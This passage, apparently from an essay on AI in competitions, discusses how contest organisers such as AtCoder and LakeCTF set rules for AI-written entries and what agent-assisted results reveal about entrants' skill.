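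Entrants have some power to resist. AIcrowd's *Clarifications on Prompts, Fine-tuning, Tool Usage, and Hidden Test Cases* withdrew prompt limits that the organisers had discussed at a meeting, after participants objected and the organisers accepted that the limits appeared inconsistent with the original rules. The wish for a large field can tempt organisers, but it can also protect entrants, because unhappy entrants soon leave.

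### Entries written by AI

AI systems now write many contest entries, so AtCoder, a Japanese platform for programming contests, has had to revise its rules repeatedly. In its heuristic contests, entrants write programs to score as high as they can on optimisation problems that have no practical perfect solution. In June 2025, AtCoder welcomed AI in these contests as a support for creativity and banned only the automatic generation of many candidate programs (*Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, 2025). In its algorithm contests, it banned all use of AI except to translate the problem (*Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC*, 2025).

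That December, an agent from the company Sakana AI entered a heuristic contest by special permission and beat 804 human participants, using about $1,300 of computing. By July 2026, ordinary entrants could break the ban on automated search without knowing it. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that some chat services had started to test and improve code repeatedly by themselves, even after a normal request.

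Since late August 2026, AtCoder has banned AI from its short heuristic contests, except for translation and approved code-completion tools. According to its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), the old rules no longer ensured that results depended on participants' own reasoning, and people who could afford better AI had too large an advantage. For long contests, AtCoder plans one division for humans only and another that allows AI. It may later offer every entrant the same official AI service with a fixed spending limit, which would address unequal budgets better than a ban that is hard to enforce.

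Other organisers have chosen different rules, depending on what they want from a contest. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy*, for a computer security contest, bans language models because beginners lose the will to learn when others solve a challenge with a single request. The Wisconsin contest calls coding agents "allowed and expected", provided that teams check the output and say which tools they used. The Alignment Research Center also encourages language models, but asks entrants to label any explanation of their code that they haven't verified. The rules of PokéAgent and The Learning Agency read as if they were written before language models became an issue. They permit "automated machine learning tools", a phrase that can also cover tools that only search for good settings.

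There is disagreement about how much contests still reveal about the people who enter them. Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, gave coding agents 24 hours on past contests hosted by the company DrivenData. The better of two agents would have come 20th of 573 in one contest, 251st of 2,277 in another and 19th of 37 in a third. Clark argues that contests still find exceptional people, because someone who only submits an agent's output is unlikely to beat an expert who also has an agent. Two entrants' accounts from 2026 fit this argument. Lukyanenko, in *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, chose what to try while agents wrote almost all the code, and finished 93rd of more than 6,000 teams. *i stopped coding for 11 weeks and still placed 3rd on kaggle* describes building a library of reusable instructions for agents.

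Clark's argument has weakened since he made it. The agents he tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 Codex, are no longer the best available, and newer models came first in several of the Tsinghua games without human guidance. His results also show that a high rank can reflect an entrant's budget rather than skill. The same agent could produce an entry in the top 2% in one session and in the top 50% in another, so an entrant who can pay for 20 sessions and keep the best entry has a large advantage over one who can pay for only one.

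AI authorship does less damage to conclusions about a submitted program than to conclusions about methods. A hidden final measures how well an agent flies a helicopter in new wind, and the result is equally valid whoever wrote the code. But if four teams succeed with the same technique after asking the same language model what to try, their agreement may only show what that model tends to recommend. Organisers can't detect this from the scores, so they have a strong reason to require teams to state where their ideas came from as well as who wrote the code.
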